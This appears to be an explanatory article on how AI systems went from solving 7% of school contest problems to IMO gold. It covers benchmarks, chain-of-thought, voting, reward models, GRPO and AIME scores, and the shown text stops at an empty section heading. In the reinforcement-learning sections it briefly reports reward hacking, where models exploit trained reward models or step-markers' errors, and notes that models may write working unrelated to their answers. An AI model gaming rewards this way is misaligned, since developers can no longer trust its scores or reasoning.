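# How AI went from failing school contest mathematics to olympiad gold, and how to judge the record

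## Mathematics contests and the scale of human skill

Mathematics contests are timed examinations in which students solve unfamiliar problems with school-level methods. AI researchers use the same problems to measure how well machines reason. In March 2021 the best language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, solved about 7% of a set of school contest problems. In July 2024 two systems from Google DeepMind together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026), the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced in July 2026 that their systems had earned full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants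 achieved.

### The contest ladder

Many of the problems that AI developers test on come from the United States, where the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs a series of contests that get harder at each stage. The first stage consists of the AMC 10, for students up to grade 10, and the AMC 12, for students up to grade 12. Each has 25 multiple-choice questions and lasts 75 minutes. The AMC 12, the harder of the two, covers the whole high-school curriculum except calculus. According to the MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*, over 300,000 students take an AMC paper, though that total includes the AMC 8 for younger students.

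The best scorers go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions, lasts three hours and takes only whole numbers from 0 to 999 as answers. The MAA's minimum has been to invite the best 2.5% of students on the AMC 10 and the best 5% on the AMC 12, but since 2022 the actual shares have been around 6–8% and 13–15%, according to the encyclopedia article *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*. The format changes in February 2027. Cheng (2026), in *What is the AIME?*, describes a single exam in two 90-minute parts, with fixed qualifying scores in place of percentages, so human results from then on will not be fully comparable with the older ones.

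Up to this point a student needs only right answers. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and its junior version (USAJMO) ask for written proofs, with six problems in nine hours over two days. The MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) reports that about 600 students were invited to the two olympiads, roughly the top 11% of those who took the AIME. That is about one in 500 of the 300,000 students at the first stage. A summer programme and further tests then reduce the field to the six who travel to the IMO.

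Other countries run their own selection, and each may send up to six school students, all under 20. In 2025, 110 countries sent 630 contestants. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out that a country gets six places whatever its population or the state of its schools, though its best student is plausibly among those sent. The contestants are therefore not simply the 630 best young mathematicians in the world.

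The Putnam Competition, for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico, is separate from this ladder. Virginia Tech describes it as a six-hour exam of 12 proof problems. The December 2025 exam had 4,335 entrants. The MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* lists a top score of 110 out of 120, an average of about 10 and a median of 2. Each problem is worth ten points, so at least half of the entrants did not fully solve any of them.

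### How the olympiad marks proofs and sets its medals

IMO contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but the IMO's *Regulations* ban books, calculators and computers. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so problems 3 and 6 separate the strongest contestants from the rest. According to Epoch AI, these two can be very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

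Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. The national team leaders mark their own students' scripts, and the host's markers, called coordinators, mark the same scripts independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a score, and the jury, made up of all the leaders, decides any dispute they cannot resolve. Leaders and coordinators use a marking scheme that the jury approved before the contest. Evan Chen, a coordinator who blogs as vEnhance, recounts that the first draft of one such scheme took nearly a full day. The coordinators had to solve the problem and predict what students might try before seeing any scripts. A clean proof along expected lines is quick to mark, but a messy one takes longer because the coordinators must agree how large each gap is and how many points to deduct for it, as a former reserve for an IMO team noted in a comment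 under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*.

Partial credit is scarce, so totals tend to reflect complete solutions. One British contestant in 2026 scored 7, 7, 0, 7, 7 and 1. The four complete proofs and one point of partial credit totalled 29, the minimum for gold.

The jury chooses that threshold each year rather than fixing it in advance. Under the rules, gold, silver and bronze medals must be in a ratio of about 1:2:3, and at most half of the contestants may receive a medal unless two thirds of the jury agree to go higher. Gold therefore goes to roughly one contestant in twelve. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes how the jury began in 2015 to vote using charts that show how many medals each option would produce but hide the scores, which makes it harder for team leaders to vote for their own students' interests. Contestants with equal totals get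 the same medal, so the jury can only approximate the ratio. In 2025 it awarded 72 golds, while one twelfth of the contestants would have been about 52.

The table's figures for the years up to 2025 come from the IMO's *Results*. The 2026 cut-offs are from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and the 2026 medal count is from Myers.

| Year | Contestants | Gold cut-off (of 42) | Silver cut-off | Gold medals | Share with gold |
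|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 619 | 24 | 19 | 52 | 8.4% |
| 2022 | 589 | 34 | 29 | 44 | 7.5% |
| 2023 | 618 | 32 | 25 | 54 | 8.7% |
| 2024 | 609 | 29 | 22 | 58 | 9.5% |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | 28 | 72 | 11.4% |
| 2026 | 666 | 29 | 23 | 55 | 8.3% |

The IMO gives no medals to AI systems, so a company that reports a "gold-medal standard" means a score at or above that year's human cut-off. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's scores as 28 in 2024, one point short of gold, and 35 in 2025, exactly the gold cut-off. The cut-offs vary a good deal from year to year, and 28 points would have earned gold in 2021 but only bronze in 2022. Epoch AI also called medals "a fickle metric" because people and machines find different problems hard, while the cut-off depends only on how people score. The list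 of problems a system solved is better evidence than the medal its score would have earned.

### Answers and proofs

In a final-answer problem, only the result is marked. An example, easier than most AIME problems, is to find the last two digits of 7²⁰²⁶. The last two digits of the powers of 7 run 07, 49, 43, 01 and then repeat, and 2026 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 49. A student who spots the pattern and assumes it continues gets the same mark as one who knows why it must.

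A proof problem requires contestants to explain why a statement is true. For example, they might have to show that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. Checking the first million values of n would earn no marks, because the argument must cover every case. One such argument is that n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. Any three consecutive whole numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number, so their product is a multiple of 6.

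The distinction matters because a pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Some IMO problems ask for a particular number or formula, but a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points, according to Epoch AI. A system could therefore answer every such problem correctly and still score very little.

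Final-answer problems are also easier for AI developers to grade than proof problems. A computer can instantly compare an answer with the key, and can do this millions of times, but checking a proof written in ordinary prose takes an expert or a program good enough to replace one.

### How the machines work

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers show it enormous amounts of text and adjust the parameters until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To answer a question, the model produces one token after another. Each choice is usually partly random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out its working at length before giving an answer.

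Most of that learning comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. The scoring has to be automatic and fast, so problems with a short final answer suit the method well. In mid-2025, Epoch AI cited the reliance on such problems as a reason language models were still weak at proofs.

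One way around this difficulty is to have a computer check the proofs. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a person or an AI system writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. The computer then verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier theorems. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem as written in the code is true, but Lean does not check that the code states the same problem as the exam paper. For the 2024 silver result, human experts had to translate the problems into formal languages before the systems could start. Formal proofs are also long and hard for most mathematicians to read.

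Test-time compute is the computation a system uses on a problem after training. Developers can increase it by letting the model write more working, running many attempts in parallel, or having the model criticise and repair its own drafts. Huang and Yang (2025) used the third method in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model limited to 32,768 tokens of working per query. On olympiad problems, it nearly always used all of these tokens on its first draft, and Huang and Yang judged the limit too low for a typical IMO problem. They sent the draft back for repeated rounds of checking and correction, which gave the model more computation for each problem.

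### What to ask of a result

Contest scores look comparable because they share a scale, but the conditions behind them vary widely. These questions catch most of the differences.

- Which problems did the system face, and who chose them? A complete paper leaves a developer no room to select. Even then, a paper with an easy geometry problem may suit a system that a hard combinatorics problem (one about counting and arrangement) would stop.
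- What form of answer did it have to give: a number, a proof in prose, or a proof in a language such as Lean?
- How many attempts did it have, and who or what picked the one that counted? A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has about a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 independent tries (1 − 0.9³²). That is a useful ability if something can reliably pick out the good attempt, and much less useful if nothing can.
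- How much time and computation did it use? Google DeepMind's systems needed two to three days in 2024, and its 2025 system finished within the contestants' 4.5 hours. The clock is a weaker limit on a machine than on a person, however, since a company can run any number of copies in parallel during the same hours.
- Which tools and what help did it have? Huang and Yang switched off web search and code. Google DeepMind gave its 2025 model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach the IMO.
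- Who graded the work, and what did they vouch for? IMO coordinators confirmed that Google DeepMind's 2025 answers were complete and correct. As Luong and Lockhart acknowledge, they did not examine the system that produced them. The essay *IMO 2025* (2025) asks for more than that, namely tests under published conditions that an arbiter outside the AI companies sets.
- Were the problems new to the model? The IMO's rules call for problems that no other contest has used, and keep them secret until the exam is over. The AIME is less strict, and Huang and Yang cite a finding that 8 of the 30 problems in its 2025 papers had close analogues online beforehand. Any paper loses its novelty once solutions appear on the web, at least for models that train on text collected after that.

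## Training language models to find the right answer

The 7% figure for March 2021 comes from MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing systems) that grades only final answers. Within four years, the best published score passed 97%, and most of the methods behind that rise are still in use.

### The MATH benchmark and its first scores

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of 12,500 problems from school contests, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver has to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of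 different colours.

A model must put its final answer in a marked box. A program ignores the working and checks that the boxed answer matches the answer key exactly, except for trivial differences such as 0.5 for 1/2 or a missing unit.

The first scores ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%. The lowest came from a 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that was given eight solved examples in its prompt (the text a user gives a model). The highest came from GPT-2, an older model with only 1.5 billion parameters, after extra training on mathematics exercises and the MATH training problems. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 5.2%, so size alone improved scores little. The best GPT-2 model solved about 15% of the easiest problems and 4% of the hardest. It was also badly overconfident, often assigning a probability near 100% to its wrong answers.

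For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. Three others got 13, 14 and 15. The last two got 18, or 90%. One of them had taken the USAMO several times, and the other had won three IMO gold medals and missed two questions because of arithmetic errors. With so few people, and with each question worth five percentage points, these scores are only a rough scale and don't show how an average student would do.

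People solve such problems by writing out their working, so Hendrycks and colleagues had the best GPT-2 model do the same. Its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They attributed this to a snowball effect, in which one mistaken step led to more. Even when they gave a smaller GPT-2 model all of a correct solution except the final answer, it got the answer right only about 40% of the time.

### Writing out the steps

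On easier problems, however, training on worked solutions soon gave better results than training on answers alone. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of them when trained on worked solutions, compared with 5.2% when trained to give the answer straight away.

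Large models turned out not to need such training. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. One test question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed only answers, but when they also showed the working, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, which was Google's largest language model at the time.

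The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they wrote none, which fits GPT-2's earlier failure.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped. When they had the model write a row of dots in place of the working, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the extra computation in a longer answer was not enough to explain it. The benefit also disappeared when the working came after the answer. This suggests that the model was using the intermediate results, and that the examples did more than help it recall relevant facts.

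### Training on mathematical text

Prompting alone was not enough on MATH. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) gave the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, four worked solutions in its prompt, and it scored 8.8%. They then continued its training on a collection that included 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They kept the formulas when they stripped out the web code, so the model trained on complete equations. The resulting model, Minerva, scored 33.6% with one answer per problem and no calculator.

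The smallest Minerva model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, higher than a PaLM model more than sixty times its size that had not been trained on the extra mathematical text.

A rise that steep could be due to contamination, meaning that the training text included test problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that the middle-sized Minerva model answered correctly most consistently, searched for them in the mathematical web pages it was trained on, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems the model had solved, and it did not do clearly better on the originals. These checks are small, but they make simple recall an unlikely explanation for most of the gain.

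### Taking a vote

A model's answers to the same problem vary from one attempt to the next. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed taking the commonest one. For m attempts with final answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns the answer a with the largest count

Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where the term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if attempt i gave that answer and 0 if it did not. The method works because wrong attempts tend to go wrong in different ways and scatter their answers, while correct attempts agree.

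With 64 attempts per problem, voting raised Minerva's score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%, in June 2022.

Researchers call this a majority vote, but the right answer only needs to be the most common one. If a model is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always succeed. If one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always fail, and more attempts make failure more certain. This is why the benefit levels off. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 attempts gave 97% of the accuracy that voting could reach on MATH.

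Voting remains a standard point of comparison. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses a majority vote over 16 answers as its baseline on 150 competition questions. Its method overturns that vote only if enough of eight further attempts agree on a different answer.

### Marking each step

A reward model can, at least in principle, pick out a correct answer that too few attempts reach for it to win a vote. The model is a second network that scores solutions, so a system can generate many attempts and return the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues had built an early version for GSM8K. They labelled 100 attempts at each training problem as right or wrong by the final answer, and trained a network to predict the label. Picking the best-scored of 100 attempts helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. Past 400 attempts, however, accuracy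 began to fall, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the network scored highly.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a reward model on the individual steps of solutions. They started from GPT-4 and paid people to label about 800,000 steps, from 75,000 solutions, as correct, incorrect or unclear. To get more from each label, they mostly chose solutions that their current reward model had rated highly but that had a wrong final answer.

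The trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A single step with a low probability therefore lowers the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.17.

This system solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample of the MATH test set, after training on the other 4,500 test problems. It used up to 1,860 attempts per problem, so its score is not comparable with Minerva's 33.6% for a single answer. The fair comparison is with other ways of choosing among the same attempts. A reward model trained only on final answers did slightly better than a vote, while the step-marking model did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. On 84 problems from AMC papers published after GPT-4's training text was collected,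 the step-marking model scored 53.2%, the answer-only model 49.1% and the vote 32.8%.

The two reward models were trained on different data, which could explain part of the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models, using the same solutions for both methods and labels from the large step-marking model instead of from humans. Marking steps still gave better results.

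### Rewarding correct answers

Lightman and colleagues improved how solutions were selected without changing the model that generated them, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. By early 2024, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were scoring about 53% on MATH with one attempt per problem and no tools. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) described a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with only 7 billion parameters, whose score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% through reinforcement learning. The gain was modest, but the algorithm behind it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), became widely used.

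DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied GRPO to a far larger model and published the details in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each problem q, the current model writes a group of G attempts, and a program compares each final answer with the key. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for putting the working between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The worked example below omits this second reward.

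GRPO turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage Aᵢ, which measures how much better or worse attempt i did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and gets 2 right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the two correct attempts and less likely to write the six wrong ones.

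The same reward gives a correct attempt a larger advantage when success is rare. If 7 of the 8 attempts had been correct, each of those 7 would have had an advantage of only +0.38, and the one failure would have had −2.65.

The size of the adjustment depends on the full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible. It is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

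Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model would write attempt i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising a correct attempt's probability by more than 20% adds nothing further to the objective, which keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much in one update. DeepSeek-AI found the choice of ε important because a low value lost much of the training signal and a high one could make training unstable. The last term, βD, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

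The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect from a partly written solution. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which is the main way it reduces memory use and computation.

DeepSeek-AI also changed the source of the reward. The 2024 model in *DeepSeekMath* had learned from the scores of a trained reward model. For the larger model, DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules for mathematics, because it had seen models learn to exploit trained reward models during long runs. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises without the solutions getting better.

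### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest evidence that the method works. DeepSeek-AI took a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it with reinforcement learning without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

DeepSeek-AI reported that the model's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME papers rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. With a vote over 16 attempts, accuracy reached 86.7%. (Early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give the single-attempt figure as 71.0%, from the first version of the DeepSeek paper.) The model's responses also grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, its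 use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The reward depended only on the answer and the layout, not on these habits.

The gain came from reinforcement learning, because the starting network was the same and there was no other training in between. However, at step 8,200 DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the gain therefore came from letting the model write more. The base model had also already trained on a good deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that some of the web pages in its training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

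R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained on a few thousand examples that were easier to read, then added rounds of reinforcement learning and imitation. On MATH-500, the 500-problem sample from Lightman and colleagues, R1-Zero scored 95.9% and R1 scored 97.3%.

The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The number of attempts, in the last column, matters as much as the score because it varies so much.

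| Published | System | What was new | MATH score | Attempts and test set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Training on exercises | 6.9% | One, full test set | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| June 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion | Worked solutions in the prompt | 8.8% | One, full test set | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| June 2022 | Minerva, 540 billion | Mathematical text | 33.6% | One, full test set | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
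| June 2022 | Minerva, 540 billion | Majority vote | 50.3% | 64, full test set | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Model based on GPT-4 | Step-marking reward model | 78.2% | Up to 1,860, 500 problems | Lightman and colleagues |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath-RL, 7 billion | GRPO | 51.7% | One, full test set | *DeepSeekMath* |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO on checked answers, at scale | 97.3% | One (averaged), 500 problems | *DeepSeek-R1* |

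At 97.3%, a model misses about 13 or 14 of the 500 problems, and R1-Zero and R1 differ by about seven. Differences that small are weak evidence of which system is better. Developers turned to the AIME and harder exams because of this saturation.

### New ability or better reliability?

During training, R1-Zero went from solving about one in six AIME problems to more than three in four. Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

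The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model that solves each of 100 problems on 1% of its attempts would have a single-attempt accuracy of 1%, but a 92% chance of solving any given problem at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). A trained model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20 would score 80% with either 1 or 256 attempts. The trained model would be far more useful for an exam, but the base model would solve more of the problems in 256 attempts, about 92 on average.

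*DeepSeekMath* had already reported a similar pattern in 2024. Reinforcement learning improved the result of a majority vote but left pass@k unchanged, so the training seemed to make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) extended the test to several model families, sizes and training algorithms. It concluded that the base models could already produce all of the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base models could.

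Other work supports this view. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning by starting the response with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the Chinese model Qwen3. If one word can do that, the base model must already have had much of the ability. The paper then tests the rival explanations together on hard competition problems by intervening in one base model's output. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make", so training may also add something new, though only a little.

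However, pass@k is imperfect evidence because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt ends in the right answer, and in hundreds of attempts some will do so by luck or bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues encountered this problem with the middle-sized Minerva model, whose pass@256 on MATH was 84.5%. They inspected problems that the model had solved only once in 256 tries and estimated that about 30% of those solutions were unsound. After correcting for this, they estimated that the true figure was above 68%. Base models probably benefit more from such luck than trained models, since they depend more on rare successes.

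The evidence that training gives models new abilities comes largely from artificial tasks, where researchers can control which skills a model starts with. One is Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews experiments on such tasks in which pass@k rose substantially after training, and adds theory and experiments of its own. It argues that reinforcement learning strengthens simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions it did not produce before.

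This could happen because gains on individual steps multiply over a long solution. If a solution needs ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about one time in three. The model could sometimes do each step from the start, but it had almost no chance of completing the whole solution. On this account, the two sides are partly describing the same change, one in terms of steps and the other in terms of whole problems.

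A third group of experiments changes the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This shows that training built around reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not that rewards alone can do so, because the teacher supplied solutions from outside the model.

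The evidence suggests that, in competition mathematics, rewarding a model's own attempts mainly makes it more reliable. Results on artificial tasks contradict the stronger claim that such training can never add new abilities. We cannot distinguish greater reliability from new abilities using an exam that allows one answer per question, and a developer who wants a higher score does not need to distinguish them.

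### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A program that checks only the final answer will reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues gave an early example, in which GPT-2 had to find the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) for positive a and b with a > b and ab = 8. GPT-2 gave the correct answer, 8, and the marking program gave it full credit, but its solution relied on a false inequality. It had used a standard inequality about averages with a − b where the number 2 should have been.

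This happens more often on harder problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the middle-sized Minerva model's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came from faulty or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level the estimate was 30%, though it rests on only 20 problems.

In GRPO such a solution earns the same reward as a sound one. The advantage also applies to every token of an attempt, so if a correct solution includes a false start, training reinforces the false start too. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model trained this way may write working that nobody can check or that plays no real part in producing the answer. Wen and colleagues were more hopeful in 2025, arguing that rewarding answers implicitly encourages correct reasoning. That is plausible on average, since sound reasoning reaches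 the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular solution is sound.

One possible remedy is to reward each step, which *DeepSeekMath* found worked better than rewarding only the outcome. But the marks have to come from a trained model. *DeepSeekMath* reports that around 20% of the labels in the data released by Lightman and colleagues are wrong, despite careful work by trained annotators. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step marks can learn to exploit the marker's systematic errors, and advises against using the marks naively as the main reward. Cobbe and colleagues ran into the same weakness when they searched through too many attempts. Reinforcement learning makes it worse because the model being trained adapts to the marker's errors.

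### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts. If all 8 attempts at a problem are wrong, or all 8 are right, every reward equals the mean and no attempt stands out as better than another. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

Discarding the other groups saves computation but doesn't help the model learn to solve the hardest problems. The R1-Zero run used 16 attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 is about 1.6%. R1-Zero went through its training problems only 1.6 times, so it would probably have learned nothing from such a problem. A model learns nothing from attempting a problem it never solves, so a developer can first train it on easier problems that use the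 same skills, or show it a teacher's solution.

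## Reading scores on the AIME

During 2024, the AIME replaced MATH as the usual test of final answers. Developers normally test their models on both of a year's papers, 30 problems in total. Each problem has a thousand possible answers, so a blind guess almost never succeeds.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model in the GPT-4 family, solved fewer than two problems in 15. GPT-5 solved more than 14 in August 2025. The table below shows that rise. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the scores for GPT-4o and o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI's launch page for o3 and o4-mini (2025) gives the scores with Python, a programming language the models could use for calculations, and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the company's other scores. The scores for three models from other companies come from independent tests in *MathArena*, by Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues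 (2025).

| Model | Announced | Exam | Score | Attempts per answer | Vote or selection | Tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2024 | 9.3% | One | No | None | OpenAI |
| o1 | September 2024 | 2024 | 74.4% | One | No | None | OpenAI |
| o1 | September 2024 | 2024 | 83.3% | 64 | Majority vote | None | OpenAI |
| o1 | September 2024 | 2024 | 93% | 1,000 | Learned scoring function | None | OpenAI |
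| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 2024 | 77.9% | One | No | None | DeepSeek-AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2025 | 70.0% | One | No | None | Balunovic and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 2025 | 46.4% | Not stated | Not stated | None | OpenAI |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2025 | 88.9% | Not stated | Not stated | None | OpenAI |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2025 | 98.4% | One | No | Python | OpenAI |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 2025 | 92.7% | Not stated | Not stated | None | OpenAI |
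| o4-mini | April 2025 | 2025 | 99.5% | One | No | Python | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | June 2025 | 2025 | 87.5% | One | No | None | Balunovic and colleagues |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 2025 | 90.8% | One | No | None | Balunovic and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2025 | 94.6% | Not stated | Not stated | None | OpenAI |

Scores marked "One" are averages over separate attempts. The 94.6% for GPT-5 must also be an average of some kind, because a single pass through 30 problems could give 93.3% or 96.7% but nothing in between. Results from Balunovic and colleagues support OpenAI's figures without tools. They measured 95.0% for GPT-5, 91.7% for o4-mini and 89.2% for o3, all within about a third of a problem of the company's numbers.

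### Saturation and the 2026 exam

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% with Python in April 2025, which OpenAI described as approaching saturation. *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at 99.0%, so the end of 2025 is a reasonable date for the exam's saturation. *AIME*, a leaderboard from another testing company, Vals AI, no longer adds new models because the exam is saturated. Its highest score was 98.13% in April 2026.

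*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 exam and concludes that the AIME can no longer separate the best models. MathArena gives each model four attempts at each problem, so 97% means about four wrong answers in 120.

### Several scores for one model

On the 2024 exam, o1 averaged 11.1 problems out of 15 with one attempt per problem, 12.5 with a vote over 64 attempts, and 13.9 when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts and picked the best. The last result took 30,000 written solutions to answer 30 questions. OpenAI said that 13.9 would place o1 among the top 500 students in the United States, but 11.1 is the fairer number to compare because a student gets only one attempt.

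Voting helped GPT-4o much less, raising its score from 9.3% to 13.4%, because it so rarely reached the right answer. (The main text of OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o 12%, and the appendix gives the other two numbers.)

Developers also let users choose how long a reasoning model works before it answers. Balunovic and colleagues tested o4-mini on the 2025 exam at three settings and got 61.7% at low effort, 84.2% at medium and 91.7% at high. That 30-point range is larger than the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, so a table that lists "o4-mini" without its effort setting omits important information.

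Access to Python raised o3's score from 88.9% to 98.4% and o4-mini's from 92.7% to 99.5%. The first problem of the 2025 exam shows why a computer helps. It asks for the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. A student has to notice that 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which sum to 70. A program can skip this reasoning by trying every base up to 10,000 and adding up the ones that work. OpenAI acknowledged that a computer makes the AIME meaningfully easier and warned against comparing these scores with scores obtained without tools.

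### Sampling error on a short exam

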